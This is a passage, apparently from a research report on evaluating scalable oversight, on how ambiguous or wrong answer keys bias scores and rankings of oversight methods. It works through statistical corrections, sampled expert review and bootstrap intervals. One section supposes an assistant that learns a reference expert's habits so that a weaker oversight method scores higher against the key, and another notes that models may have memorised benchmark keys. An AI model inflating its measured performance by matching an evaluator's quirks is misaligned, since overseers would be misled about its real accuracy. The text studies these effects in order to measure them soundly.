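The documentation also claims that response sets collected quickly and carelessly still rank judges reliably. The simulations behind this claim generated the judges' answers by randomly varying people's stable sets, independently of people's slips. The ranking can change if slips move people's answers towards one of the judges. Suppose 60% of experts would accept an option on reflection, but slips reduce the recorded share to 50%. A judge that gives 52% then looks better than one that gives 62%, although the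 second is closer to 60%.

### Accepting any option with enough votes

Even with perfect response sets, researchers must decide which answers to accept, because experts will list different options. Guerdan and colleagues treat an option as acceptable if the share of raters who include it passes a threshold, and they let whoever uses the ratings set that threshold. Many studies apply the same kind of rule to forced choices, accepting any option that, say, at least two of five experts picked.

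A low threshold lets mistakes into the set, and a high one removes readings that only a minority of experts hold. The next table gives the chance that an option gets enough votes from a panel of five. Under forced choice, 20% of experts pick the minority reading's answer and 4% pick a particular wrong option. With response sets, we assume that 60% include the minority answer, because many experts accept it without preferring it, and that 8% include that wrong option.

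| Votes needed | Minority answer, forced choice | Wrong option, forced choice | Minority answer, response sets | Wrong option, response sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 18% | 99% | 34% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 1.5% | 91% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 0.1% | 68% | 0.5% |

With forced choices, no threshold works well. Accepting any option with one vote misses a third of the minority answers, and if an item has three wrong options that each attract 4% of experts, there is a 47% chance of accepting at least one of them. Requiring two votes excludes nearly all the mistakes but also three-quarters of the minority answers. Response sets do much better with a threshold of two, because they distinguish the answers experts would accept from the ones they like best.

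A larger panel also helps. If 20 experts make forced choices and an option needs three votes to count as defensible, the minority answer qualifies 79% of the time and the wrong option about 4% of the time. But an answer that every expert accepts and none prefers gets no votes in a forced choice, however large the panel.

Counting votes also works only if defensible answers are more popular than mistakes, which may not hold if many experts share a misconception. Cino and colleagues compared dermatologists' diagnoses with the labels in a dataset of skin images, counting only cases where most of the dermatologists agreed. Cohen's kappa for agreement with the labels was 0.61 for images that neural networks had classified correctly, but only 0.08 for those that all the networks had misclassified.

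On the difficult images, a majority vote among the six dermatologists, all with more than 20 years of experience, would have produced an answer key that barely agreed with the labels. Some labels could be wrong, since selecting images where every network disagreed with the label also selects labelling errors. But a lesion has only one diagnosis, so expert support for two conflicting diagnoses is not evidence that both are correct.

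### Reviewing the overseer's answers afterwards

Researchers can check only the answers that overseers give instead of listing every acceptable answer in advance. This is especially attractive for reports and code, where nobody could list every good response. An obvious way to save more effort is to review only the answers that differ from the key, since the matches already look right.

Reviewing only the answers that differ from the key can only raise the overseer's score. Suppose an overseer matches the key on 80 of 100 items, and experts decide that 8 of the 20 mismatched answers are defensible. The score rises from 80% to 88%. If the experts also review the 80 matches and find 4 indefensible, because the overseer and the key made the same mistake, the score is 84%.

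| | Matches | Mismatches | Total credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Review mismatches only | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Review both | 76 | 8 | 84 |

Reviewing only the items where an overseer disagrees with the answer key can inflate the score of even an overseer with no skill. Suppose 100 two-option items each have one right answer, and the key is wrong on 10. A coin-flipper will match the key on about 50 items, including about 5 where the key is wrong. Reviewers who check only the mismatches will find the other 5 or so wrong keys and raise the score to about 55%. They will miss the items where the coin-flipper matched a wrong key, so the score will stay above the coin-flipper's true accuracy of about 50%.

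#### Discrepant analysis in medical laboratories

People who evaluate diagnostic tests call this *discrepant analysis*. They compare a new test with an established but imperfect one, retest only the specimens on which the two disagree, and treat the retest results as the truth. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a paper on evidence-based laboratory medicine, cites "discrepant testing" as an example of how researchers introduce bias. It discusses the practice under *verification bias*, which can arise when researchers establish the truth only for specimens that may not represent the rest.

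The practice is still common. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports an investigation of 62 results on which a new test for infections of the brain and its lining disagreed with the comparison methods. Further testing left 34 discrepancies unresolved, five of them because too little fluid remained. After the investigation, the new test agreed with 95.3% of positive results. When the new test did not detect the *E. coli* that the comparison test had reported, and a third test also found nothing, the result changed from a false negative to a true negative. The investigation would not have included a specimen in which both original tests missed an infection, because their results agreed.

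*Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, a study of software that reads bacterial cultures, is even closer to AI oversight. The software looked for coloured colonies in photographs of culture plates, and technologists' readings served as the reference answers. When the two disagreed, a supervisor or laboratory director reviewed the image. Some disagreements arose because leftover material on the plate had coloured the background, some because the colour was borderline, and others because the technologist had missed a colony. These causes correspond roughly to overseer error, ambiguity and reference error, respectively. The review helped explain why readings differed, but it could not reveal colonies that both the software and the technologist had missed.

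A majority vote can hide the same bias. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compares two tests for respiratory viruses. It describes retesting discordant specimens with a third method and accepting the result that two of the three methods gave. When the first two tests agree, the third can't change the outcome. The same is true if researchers add one expert to break ties between an overseer and a key. If the overseer and key disagree on 20 of 100 answers, and the expert sides with the overseer on 8 and the key on 12, the overseer scores 88% and the key 92%. Mistakes they share don't lower either score.

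The simplest safeguard is to investigate mismatches without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a microbiology paper, reports follow-up tests on discordant results but doesn't use those tests to adjust its performance figures. It also recommends calling such figures "positive and negative agreement" rather than sensitivity and specificity when the comparison test isn't a true standard. This approach is honest, but an oversight researcher still wouldn't know how often the overseer was right.

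### Reviewing a sample of matches and mismatches

To estimate defensible-answer accuracy, experts need to review matches as well, though not necessarily all of them. Researchers can draw one random sample from the matches and another from the mismatches. Let *M* be measured accuracy, *d*₁ the share of reviewed matches that experts find defensible, and *d*₀ the same share for reviewed mismatches. Then:

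estimated defensible-answer accuracy = *Md*₁ + (1 − *M*)*d*₀

In the example, *M* is 0.80, *d*₁ is 76/80 or 0.95, and *d*₀ is 8/20 or 0.40. The estimated accuracy is 0.76 + 0.08, or 84%. Reviewing only the mismatches amounts to assuming that *d*₁ is 1, which overstates accuracy by *M*(1 − *d*₁), or 4 percentage points here.

The weights matter because researchers will usually review a larger share of the mismatches than of the matches. Suppose a study has 1,000 items with the same proportions, and experts review 100 matches and 100 mismatches. They will find about 95 defensible answers among the matches and 40 among the mismatches. Pooling the two groups gives 135 out of 200, or 67.5%, which is far too low because mismatches make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the items.

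For samples of *n*₁ matches and *n*₀ mismatches, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

*M*²*d*₁(1 − *d*₁)/*n*₁ + (1 − *M*)²*d*₀(1 − *d*₀)/*n*₀

With 100 of each, the 95% interval is about 4 points either way. This covers only the uncertainty from reviewing a sample of the answers. To generalise to other items, researchers should add (*d*₁ − *d*₀)²*M*(1 − *M*)/*N* to the variance, where *N* is the total number of items. This widens the interval only slightly here.

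With 200 reviews to allocate, the most precise estimate here comes from reviewing about 130 matches and 70 mismatches. Indefensible answers are rarer among the matches, but there are four times as many matches as mismatches, so spending most of the budget on mismatches would make the estimate less precise.

Finding no problems in a small sample of matches isn't very reassuring either. If experts review 50 matches and accept them all, up to about 6% of matches could still be indefensible, which would lower the score by almost 5 points. The medical audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal found no faults in 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, but nearly 5% of such questions could still be faulty.

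#### Hiding which answer is whose

Experts may judge an answer differently if they know that it came from an AI system or that it contradicts the reference answer. They should therefore review answers without knowing where each one came from or which one is the reference. Cino and colleagues similarly hid the dataset's labels from their dermatologists, who judged both kinds of image.

Even when names are hidden, the format can reveal whether the overseer's answer matched the key's. If reviewers see two answers side by side only for mismatches, they know those items are mismatches and can guess that the rest are matches. It is better to show a single answer each time, with matches and mismatches in random order. Different reviewers can judge the overseer's answer and the key's answer to a mismatched item. Judging the key's answers on both matched and mismatched items also lets researchers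 estimate how common reference errors are.

The person who wrote the key shouldn't review it, since they will probably recognise their own answer. In the study of bacterial cultures, the discordant images went back to the laboratories that had originally read them, which made independent review harder.

If several reviewers judge each answer, researchers still need a vote threshold, and it should be the same for matches and mismatches. If one favourable vote out of three is enough to accept a mismatch, it should also be enough to keep a match. Requiring all three votes to keep a match would bias the estimate downwards compared with requiring one vote in both cases.

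#### Persuasive justifications

Experts often need to see an overseer's reasoning because it may contain a reading they hadn't considered. But a fluent justification can also persuade them to accept a bad answer, as may have happened in the review of research reports by Hwang and colleagues. That review covered only disagreements, so it would have missed passages that the experts and the judge had misjudged in the same way.

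In the example with 100 items, 12 of the 20 mismatched answers are indefensible. If reviewers accept 4 of those 12 because they are well written, the estimate rises from 84% to 88%, which cancels out the benefit of reviewing the matches.

Researchers can measure how justifications affect experts' judgments by asking experts to judge each answer before and after reading its justification. A change of mind doesn't show whether the justification informed the expert or merely persuaded them, so the sample should also include known bad answers with equally polished justifications. For example, if justifications raise the acceptance of good answers from 70% to 90%, researchers should check whether they also raise the acceptance of bad ones.

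| Acceptance of bad answers | Gap between good and bad before reading | Gap after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 25% | 60 points | 65 points |
| Rises from 10% to 40% | 60 points | 50 points |

In the first case, justifications help experts distinguish good answers from bad ones, although they also accept more bad answers than before. In the second, experts would do better without the justifications. The two acceptance rates can also be used in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the final estimate, provided the planted answers are about as hard to judge as the real ones.

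#### When reviewers share the mistake

Blind review can't correct a misconception that the reviewers share. This matters most for answers that match the key. If most experts in a field believe something false, an overseer trained on their work will probably repeat it, the key will contain the same error, and a reviewer from the same field will approve the answer.

If reviewers notice only half of the indefensible matches, the example really contains 8 of them, not the 4 that reviewers found. The overseer's accuracy would then be 80% (72 defensible matches plus 8 defensible mismatches) instead of 84%, which cancels the apparent gain from the review.

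Shared misconceptions can also make the estimate too low, which is a serious problem for scalable oversight. An overseer that knows more than the experts will sometimes be right where the key is wrong, and reviewers who share the experts' misconception will reject its answer. Some of the 12 rejected mismatches could be correct answers rejected for this reason.

For some tasks, researchers can check reviewers against evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a biopsy or the result of running a program. They can include items where this evidence has shown the popular answer to be wrong, and count how many of these mistakes the reviewers notice. No such evidence exists for a question about a story's message, so the best option for those questions is to recruit reviewers with different training.

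The overlap between two such reviewers gives a rough idea of how many mistakes both have missed. Suppose each finds 4 indefensible matches, and 2 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 4, which suggests that each finds about half of the total, so the total is about 8. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, from how many marked animals they catch again. The estimate assumes that the reviewers miss mistakes independently. If they share some misconceptions, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the true number is probably higher than 8.

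## Do ambiguous references change which oversight method looks better?

Most oversight studies compare methods, such as debate and consultancy, or people working with and without an assistant. A flawed answer key can lower every method's score without distorting the comparison, but it does distort the comparison when it lowers one method's score more than another's.

### When the order survives

If a right answer earns credit with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, measured accuracy is *b* + (*a* − *b*)*v*, where *v* is true accuracy. When *a* and *b* are the same for two methods, the difference between their measured accuracies, *M*₁ and *M*₂, is:

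*M*₁ − *M*₂ = (*a* − *b*)(*v*₁ − *v*₂)

The better method scores higher as long as *a* is greater than *b*. Researchers may also report the *gap recovered*, which is the share of the distance between unaided and expert performance that a method closes. If *M*₀ and *M*ₑ are the measured accuracies of the unaided overseer and the expert, *b* disappears from each subtraction and (*a* − *b*) cancels:

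(*M*₁ − *M*₀) / (*M*ₑ − *M*₀) = (*v*₁ − *v*₀) / (*v*ₑ − *v*₀)

For example, suppose the true accuracies are 60% unaided, 80% with the method and 95% for the expert, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1. The measured accuracies are then 58%, 74% and 86%. The method's gain shrinks from 20 points to 16, but it still recovers 57% of the gap between unaided and expert accuracy.

The proof holds only if *a* and *b* are the same in every condition. They can differ slightly when each condition uses different questions. In their sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues used separate random sets of 100 questions with and without the model's help. If 10% of questions were ambiguous, two such sets would typically differ by three or four ambiguous questions. With a match rate of 0.5, that would change the comparison by less than 2 points.

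### Which expert score to use

The gap recovered also depends on the expert's score, which researchers often have to guess. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the model's help raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 75.4% on MMLU and from 48.6% to 76.8% on QuALITY.

| Expert score | Gap recovered, MMLU | Gap recovered, QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate (90% and 93.5%) | 55% | 63% |
| 100% | 43% | 55% |

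The cancellation in the proof works only if the expert's score is measured against the same flawed key as the other scores. The formula should use the score of a second expert who is as good as the key's author, because the author would score 100% against the key and the second expert would not.

Nobody has measured that score for MMLU, but an audit of the answer key narrows the range. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 of the questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole set contain errors, including unclear questions, wrong keys and questions with several right options. An expert who answered every sound question correctly and never matched a faulty key would score 93.5%, so the gap recovered would be 50%. The estimated expert score of 90% therefore implies that the expert also gets about 4% of the sound questions wrong. To score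 100%, an expert would have to match every faulty key too, so the 43% gap recovered calculated from that score is almost certainly too low.

### How the order can reverse

The match rate can differ between methods, and when it does, measured accuracy may rank them in the wrong order. In the next table, a fifth of the items are ambiguous. The unaided overseer has 60% defensible-answer accuracy and the expert has 100%. Both have a match rate of 0.5, so the overseer scores 54% and the expert scores 90%.

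| Method | Defensible-answer accuracy | Match rate | Measured accuracy | True gap recovered | Measured gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5 | 81.0% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 87% | 0.8 | 83.5% | 68% | 82% |

Method A is better, but method B looks better on both measures. Dividing both scores by the 90% ceiling gives 90% for A and 93% for B, so they stay in the wrong order. No correction that treats every method alike can fix the order.

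The reversal can happen without extreme numbers. Method B overtakes A once B's match rate passes about 0.66. If B's match rate stays at 0.8, B overtakes A once about 11% of items are ambiguous.

An assistant that has learned the habits of the expert who wrote the reference answers could make the worse oversight method look better. Suppose method B gives people an assistant trained on that expert's past verdicts. The assistant has learned that the expert usually prefers ironic readings, so when a question asks about a story's message, it recommends the ironic answer. People who could defend either answer tend to follow the recommendation, which matches the reference answer. Suppose also that method B is slightly less accurate than method A on questions with one right answer. The extra matches on ambiguous questions would hide this.

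Researchers could test for this by scoring both methods against a second expert whose verdicts the assistant has never seen. If both methods then have a match rate of 0.5, A still scores 81%, but B falls to 78.3%.

#### Evidence that models learn the key

Wrong labels can change which image-recognition models look better. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets and had five people check each label selected for review. On images with wrong labels, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, but matched the corrected labels less often, because the larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the data.

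Correcting the labels didn't change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet, because mislabelled images were too rare. But if their share rose by 6 percentage points, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Scores on the original labels would not show this change. These results concern wrong reference labels, not ambiguous ones, because Northcutt and colleagues left out images for which people thought both labels fit.

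Language models may have learned some exam keys too. Gema and colleagues found that in two MMLU subjects, formal logic and professional law, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, and they suggest that the models had memorised the questions. Another possible explanation for law is that many of the questions are based on US law without this being stated, so a model that answers according to US law will match the key without having seen it.

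People can also learn patterns in an answer key if they see the answers. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question, but participants' accuracy with the model improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work. Learning during the experiment therefore explains little of the gain. The model may still have learned such patterns in training, since multiple-choice questions of this kind are common on the web.

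How often a model matches the reference answers also depends on who supplied them. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared three model judges with two groups of people who had chosen between pairs of AI answers. All three judges agreed more with ordinary crowdworkers than with screened experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Whether one of these judges scores higher than a human overseer could therefore depend on whom the researchers hired to supply the reference answers.

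#### How large the effect can be

The share of ambiguous items limits how much they can distort a comparison between methods. A method can lose at most its credit for each ambiguous item, so if 10% of items are ambiguous, they can change one method's lead over another by at most 10 percentage points.

In the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters rated 10% of the answer keys as arguable, and judges scored 10 points higher in debate than in consultancy. The arguable questions could explain the whole difference only if judges matched every arguable key in debate and none in consultancy, which is very unlikely.

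A question with a wrong key can shift the gap between two methods by two marks, because one method can lose a mark for a right answer while the other gains a mark for a wrong one. Even if all the faulty MMLU questions had wrong keys, they could account for at most about 13 of the 18.2 points that participants gained from the model's help. The 100 questions in each condition might have included more faulty ones than average, but only a very unlucky sample would explain the entire gain.

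### Do rankings change in practice?

Rankings usually stay the same when the scores are far apart. Jha used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts compared each pair of answers. On items where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' labels ranked the six models that wrote the answers in the same order.

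Jha rightly warns against taking much comfort from this. Changing the group typically moved the difference between two models' win rates by 2.6 points (one standard deviation), so any two models less than about 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping places. One pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would change place rises from 28% to 86%.

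Oversight studies tend to compare only a few methods, so the size of the lead matters more than the number of methods. By the same calculation, a 3-point lead has about a 12% chance of reversing when different people provide the labels, and a 10-point lead has almost no chance of reversing. These estimates apply to preference judgments like those in MultiPref, and other tasks may be more or less sensitive to who provides the labels.

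The rule for settling split votes can also change the ranking. The two experts disagreed on half of the MultiPref items, so the rule often decided the label. Jha tried five rules, and four gave the same ranking. The fifth changed the rank of four of the six models because it favoured the first answer over a tie and a tie over the second answer, while people in the dataset chose the second answer far more often.

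Changes in ranking can also be sampling noise. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions from MMLU's virology section, one Llama model rose from 16th to joint first. But the first and 16th models had been only 3 points apart. After the removal, about 43 of the 100 questions remained, so the difference between 93% and 91% is a single question.

In another of their results, GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when only sound questions counted. Removing faulty questions could cause such a drop only if at least four-fifths of the subject's questions were faulty, and no subject had an error rate above virology's 57%. The faulty questions alone therefore can't explain the drop, and the two scores probably came from runs that differed in some other way.

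*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) checks for noise more systematically. It compares how 11 search models rank on four datasets under human labels and under labels from language models. On the main measure, the order of 27 of the 220 model pairs differs between the two kinds of label. For 20 of those 27, the order under human labels was itself uncertain, meaning that the pair swapped places in more than 5% of random resamples of the queries.

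### Splitting the items by expert agreement

Researchers can check whether ambiguous references distort the results by comparing methods separately on items where experts agree and items where they don't. In the chest X-ray study by Elangovan and colleagues, independent radiologists matched 95% of the reference answers when the panel that set them was unanimous, but only 63% when the panel split three to two. The radiologists' lead over AI models was also smaller on the split cases. The table shows the results for Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced.

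| Finding | Vote | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Model's accuracy | Lead in accuracy | Lead in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 | 22 |
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 | −3 |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 7 | 35 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 3 | −3 |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 7 | 7 |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 3 | 6 |

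Averaged over all findings and models, the radiologists' lead in F1, which combines precision and recall, was close to zero on the 3–2 X-rays, but they kept some of their lead in accuracy.

A lead this small could come from errors in the majority verdicts, even if the model reads difficult X-rays much worse than a radiologist. Suppose the majority verdict on a 3–2 X-ray is right 60% of the time, independently of the readers' mistakes. Then *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, so any true lead shrinks to a fifth of its size. A 26-point lead would become about 5 points, which matches the drop for support devices. The model could also have been closer to the radiologists on the harder X-rays, and we can't distinguish the two explanations using the scores.

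Elangovan and colleagues also report an apparent reversal between models. Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on the 3–2 X-rays but worse on the unanimous ones. The 3–2 groups above contain only 50 to 142 X-rays per finding, so this reversal could easily be due to chance.

Their results on much larger datasets support the same conclusion. In one of these datasets, MNLI, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

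| Model | 5–0 (5,759 items) | 4–1 (2,457 items) | 3–2 (1,599 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 89% | 78% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 87% | 75% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Mistral | 69% | 63% | 50% |

The gap between the best and worst models falls from 20 points to 11, but the order never changes. The linear rule predicts this if all the models lose credit in the same way. Contested items mostly make these models harder to tell apart, without favouring the wrong one.

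#### Dermatologists and an AI system

Experts can still score higher than an AI system when the reference is uncertain, as a study of skin conditions shows. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested an AI system on cases from Stanford Health Care. A panel of three dermatologists reviewed each case and provided the reference diagnosis. The AI system and the Stanford dermatologist who had originally assessed the case each earned credit if the panel's top diagnosis was among their first three.

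| Photographs | Panel's agreement | Stanford dermatologists | AI system | Dermatologists' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken in a clinic | All three agreed | 91.5% | 81.6% | 9.9 |
| Taken in a clinic | Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% | 0.0 |
| Taken in a clinic | None agreed | 61.6% | 63.0% | −1.4 |
| Taken by the patient | All three agreed | 94.9% | 72.2% | 22.7 |
| Taken by the patient | Two agreed | 87.3% | 75.7% | 11.6 |
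| Taken by the patient | None agreed | 72.9% | 61.6% | 11.3 |

On clinic photographs, the dermatologists went from clearly leading the AI system to trailing it by 1.4 points. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that the AI system is better on difficult cases. On patients' own photographs, the dermatologists' lead halved but was still above 11 points when no two panel members agreed. That estimate is also uncertain because the intervals for the two scores overlap.

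Some of the disagreement must come from missing information, since a photograph may not be enough to identify a disease. If the choice of reference answer among several candidates is nearly arbitrary, a better diagnostician will score only slightly higher than a worse one.

#### The cost of keeping only agreed items

Comparing methods only on unanimous items, where the answer key is most trustworthy, shrinks the sample. Only 27.6% of the MultiPref items had unanimous verdicts within both groups, and Jha notes that these were the easier ones.

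The remaining items may also test a different skill. Of the 162 X-rays with a unanimous verdict on heart size, only six showed an enlarged heart, compared with about half of the 3–2 X-rays. A reader who always answered "no" would match 96% of the unanimous verdicts, compared with 91% for Gemini 3. The radiologists' 35-point lead in F1 on these X-rays depends heavily on the six that showed an enlarged heart.

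Using only the items experts agree on can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 70 of 100 items are easy, 20 are hard but have one right answer, and 10 are ambiguous. Experts agree only on the easy ones. Method C, unlike method D, is designed for hard questions.

| Method | Easy items | Hard items | Agreed items only | All 90 items with one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 93% | 80% | 93% | 90% |
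| D | 95% | 60% | 95% | 87% |

D scores higher than C on the items where experts agree, although C is better overall and much better on the items that matter most for overseeing capable AI systems. If experts discuss the contested items, researchers can put the hard questions that have one right answer back into the comparison.

The results can also be circular. Elangovan and colleagues studied about 200,000 breast-screening cases but had no independent doctor to compare with the AI system. Instead, they drew the "human" answers at random from the expert votes used to make the answer key. This simulated doctor was 42 points more accurate than the AI system on unanimous cases and 25 points more accurate on split ones. But an answer drawn from unanimous votes always matches the key, so the 42-point lead doesn't show how accurate a real doctor would be.

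### When a correction removes a significant difference

Correcting scores for errors in the answer key adds uncertainty. *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from eBay. Hired judges decided whether each of the top three results was relevant for 3,426 searches from January and 6,868 from February. They marked 62.6% of January's results as relevant and 63.85% of February's. The difference had a p-value of 0.011, so it looked like a real change in the search engine.

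An in-house expert then checked 143 of the judgments. The hired judges had accepted 43 of the 59 results that the expert found relevant and rejected 67 of the 84 that the expert found irrelevant. Goldberg and colleagues used these rates in the same formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which raised the two scores to 80.5% and 82.8%. The difference between them nearly doubled, but the standard error of each score grew to about 9 points and the p-value rose to 0.84. Goldberg and colleagues concluded that the improvement was illusory.

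The conclusion may be right, but the correction doesn't establish it. Both months' scores rely on the same 143 checks. If those checks make the judges look too strict, both corrected scores are too high, and most of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. But Goldberg and colleagues treated the two errors as independent. If we redraw the checks and use each draw for both months, February stays ahead whenever its raw score is ahead, so the p-value stays near 0.012. This is consistent with their derivation, in which known error rates would leave the significance unchanged.

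A bigger problem is that the original p-value of 0.011 is based on the wrong sample size. The calculation uses the spread of scores between searches, where each score is an average over three results, but it counts results rather than searches, which triples the sample size. Counting searches gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the difference was never significant.

The correction also assumes that the judges were equally accurate in both months. The company that supplied them may have used different people in February. If the February judges accepted relevant results 1.5 percentage points more often, that would explain the whole difference. Testing this would have required checking the judges' accuracy separately for each month.

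Separate error rates for each method can also change the order of the scores. Goldberg and colleagues prove that one pair of error rates shared by all systems can't do this, but point out that it can happen when different judges assess different versions of a search engine. It can also happen when oversight methods have different match rates.

#### Error or ambiguity?

Goldberg and colleagues treat every disagreement with the expert as a mistake. They justify this partly by pointing to eBay's detailed guidelines, which give many otherwise ambiguous cases one defensible answer. For example, basketball shoes don't count as relevant to the search "basketball", because a shopper who wants shoes can easily add "shoes" to the search, while one who wants a ball would struggle to exclude them.

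Where no such rule exists, Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates the judges' errors and makes real differences harder to detect. This may have happened in their second example, which uses search results from a research competition. Volunteers accepted only 45% and 28% of the documents that experts found relevant in the two leading systems' results, yet they marked more than half of each system's top 20 results as relevant. The formula raises both scores above 100%, so the corrected scores can't be used to tell which system is better.

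### Intervals for corrected differences

To find out whether a corrected lead could be chance, researchers can use *bootstrapping*. They repeat the whole analysis on thousands of artificial datasets, each drawn at random from the real one:

1. Draw items with replacement until there are as many as in the original study. Keep both methods' answers and all the expert labels attached to each item.
2. If the same few experts labelled many items, draw experts with replacement as well, and rebuild the key from the labels of those drawn.
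3. Redraw the reviewed answers or keys, and use them to re-estimate the error rates, match rates or ceiling.
4. Correct both methods' scores and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Keeping both methods' answers to each item together during resampling matters because two methods often fail on the same hard items. Jha's comparison of rankings likewise uses the same resampled items for both sets of labels. When the expert labels stay attached to their items, resampling the items already accounts for random errors in the answer key, so resampling the labels within each item as well would count those errors twice.

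The bootstrap needs to resample experts separately from items because one expert's strict reading can affect hundreds of items in the same direction. With only three or four experts, the resulting interval is rough. With one expert, bootstrapping can't estimate how another expert's answers would have differed.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) studies how rankings change when some annotators drop out. If an item's label depends on one vote, removing one annotator can flip it, and enough flips can reorder methods with close scores. The paper's method estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives an item partial credit when its label is uncertain. This avoids sudden flips, but the model assumes one true label per item, so it can treat a minority reading as unreliability. The intervals also come from resampling only the items, so they leave out uncertainty about the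 annotators.

In the third step, if the error rates are the same for both methods, each draw of those rates should apply to both. If the rates may differ, researchers need to review answers from each method and redraw the two samples separately.

Suppose two methods score 84% and 78% on the same 400 two-option items, and only one method is marked correct on 14% of the items. Experts review 100 reference answers and find 8 wrong. If these errors are independent of the methods' mistakes, the corrected scores are 90.5% and 83.3%, a lead of 7.1 points.

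| Treatment of the data | Approximate 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|
| Items and key errors both shared | 2.7 to 11.5 points |
| Items shared, key errors treated as independent | −0.8 to 15.1 points |
| Items and key errors both treated as independent | −2.1 to 16.4 points |

The same data show a clear lead in the first row and an uncertain one in the others, and only the first row is right for this example.

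The gap recovered needs the same treatment, because the unaided score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For the 55% recovered on MMLU, a rough calculation gives an interval of 41% to 70% if participants' mistakes were unrelated, and 27% to 84% if they all tended to miss the same questions. Neither interval includes uncertainty about the expert's score of 90%. Nobody measured that score, so there is no data to resample, and the best option is to report the gap recovered for several plausible expert scores.

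#### Reviewing only the answers that differ

If two methods may have different match rates, researchers can compare the methods without estimating those rates. When both methods give the same answer to an item, that answer is defensible for both or for neither, so the item doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Experts therefore need to review only the items on which the methods give different answers. Unlike reviewing only the answers that don't match the key, this doesn't bias the comparison, but it doesn't show how accurate either method is.

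Suppose methods A and B answer the same 400 items and differ on 80. Reviewers who don't know which method gave which answer, or what the key says, reach these verdicts:

| Reviewers' verdict | Items | Key matches A | Key matches B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's answer is defensible | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Only B's answer is defensible | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Both are defensible | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| Neither is defensible | 8 | 0 | 0 |
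| *Total* | 80 | 34 | 38 |

Against the key, B leads by 4 items, or 1 percentage point. In defensible-answer accuracy, A leads by 12 items, or 3 points, because B's lead against the key came from the 24 items where both answers were defensible. The 95% interval for A's lead is about −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero, so more items would be needed to conclude that A is the better method.
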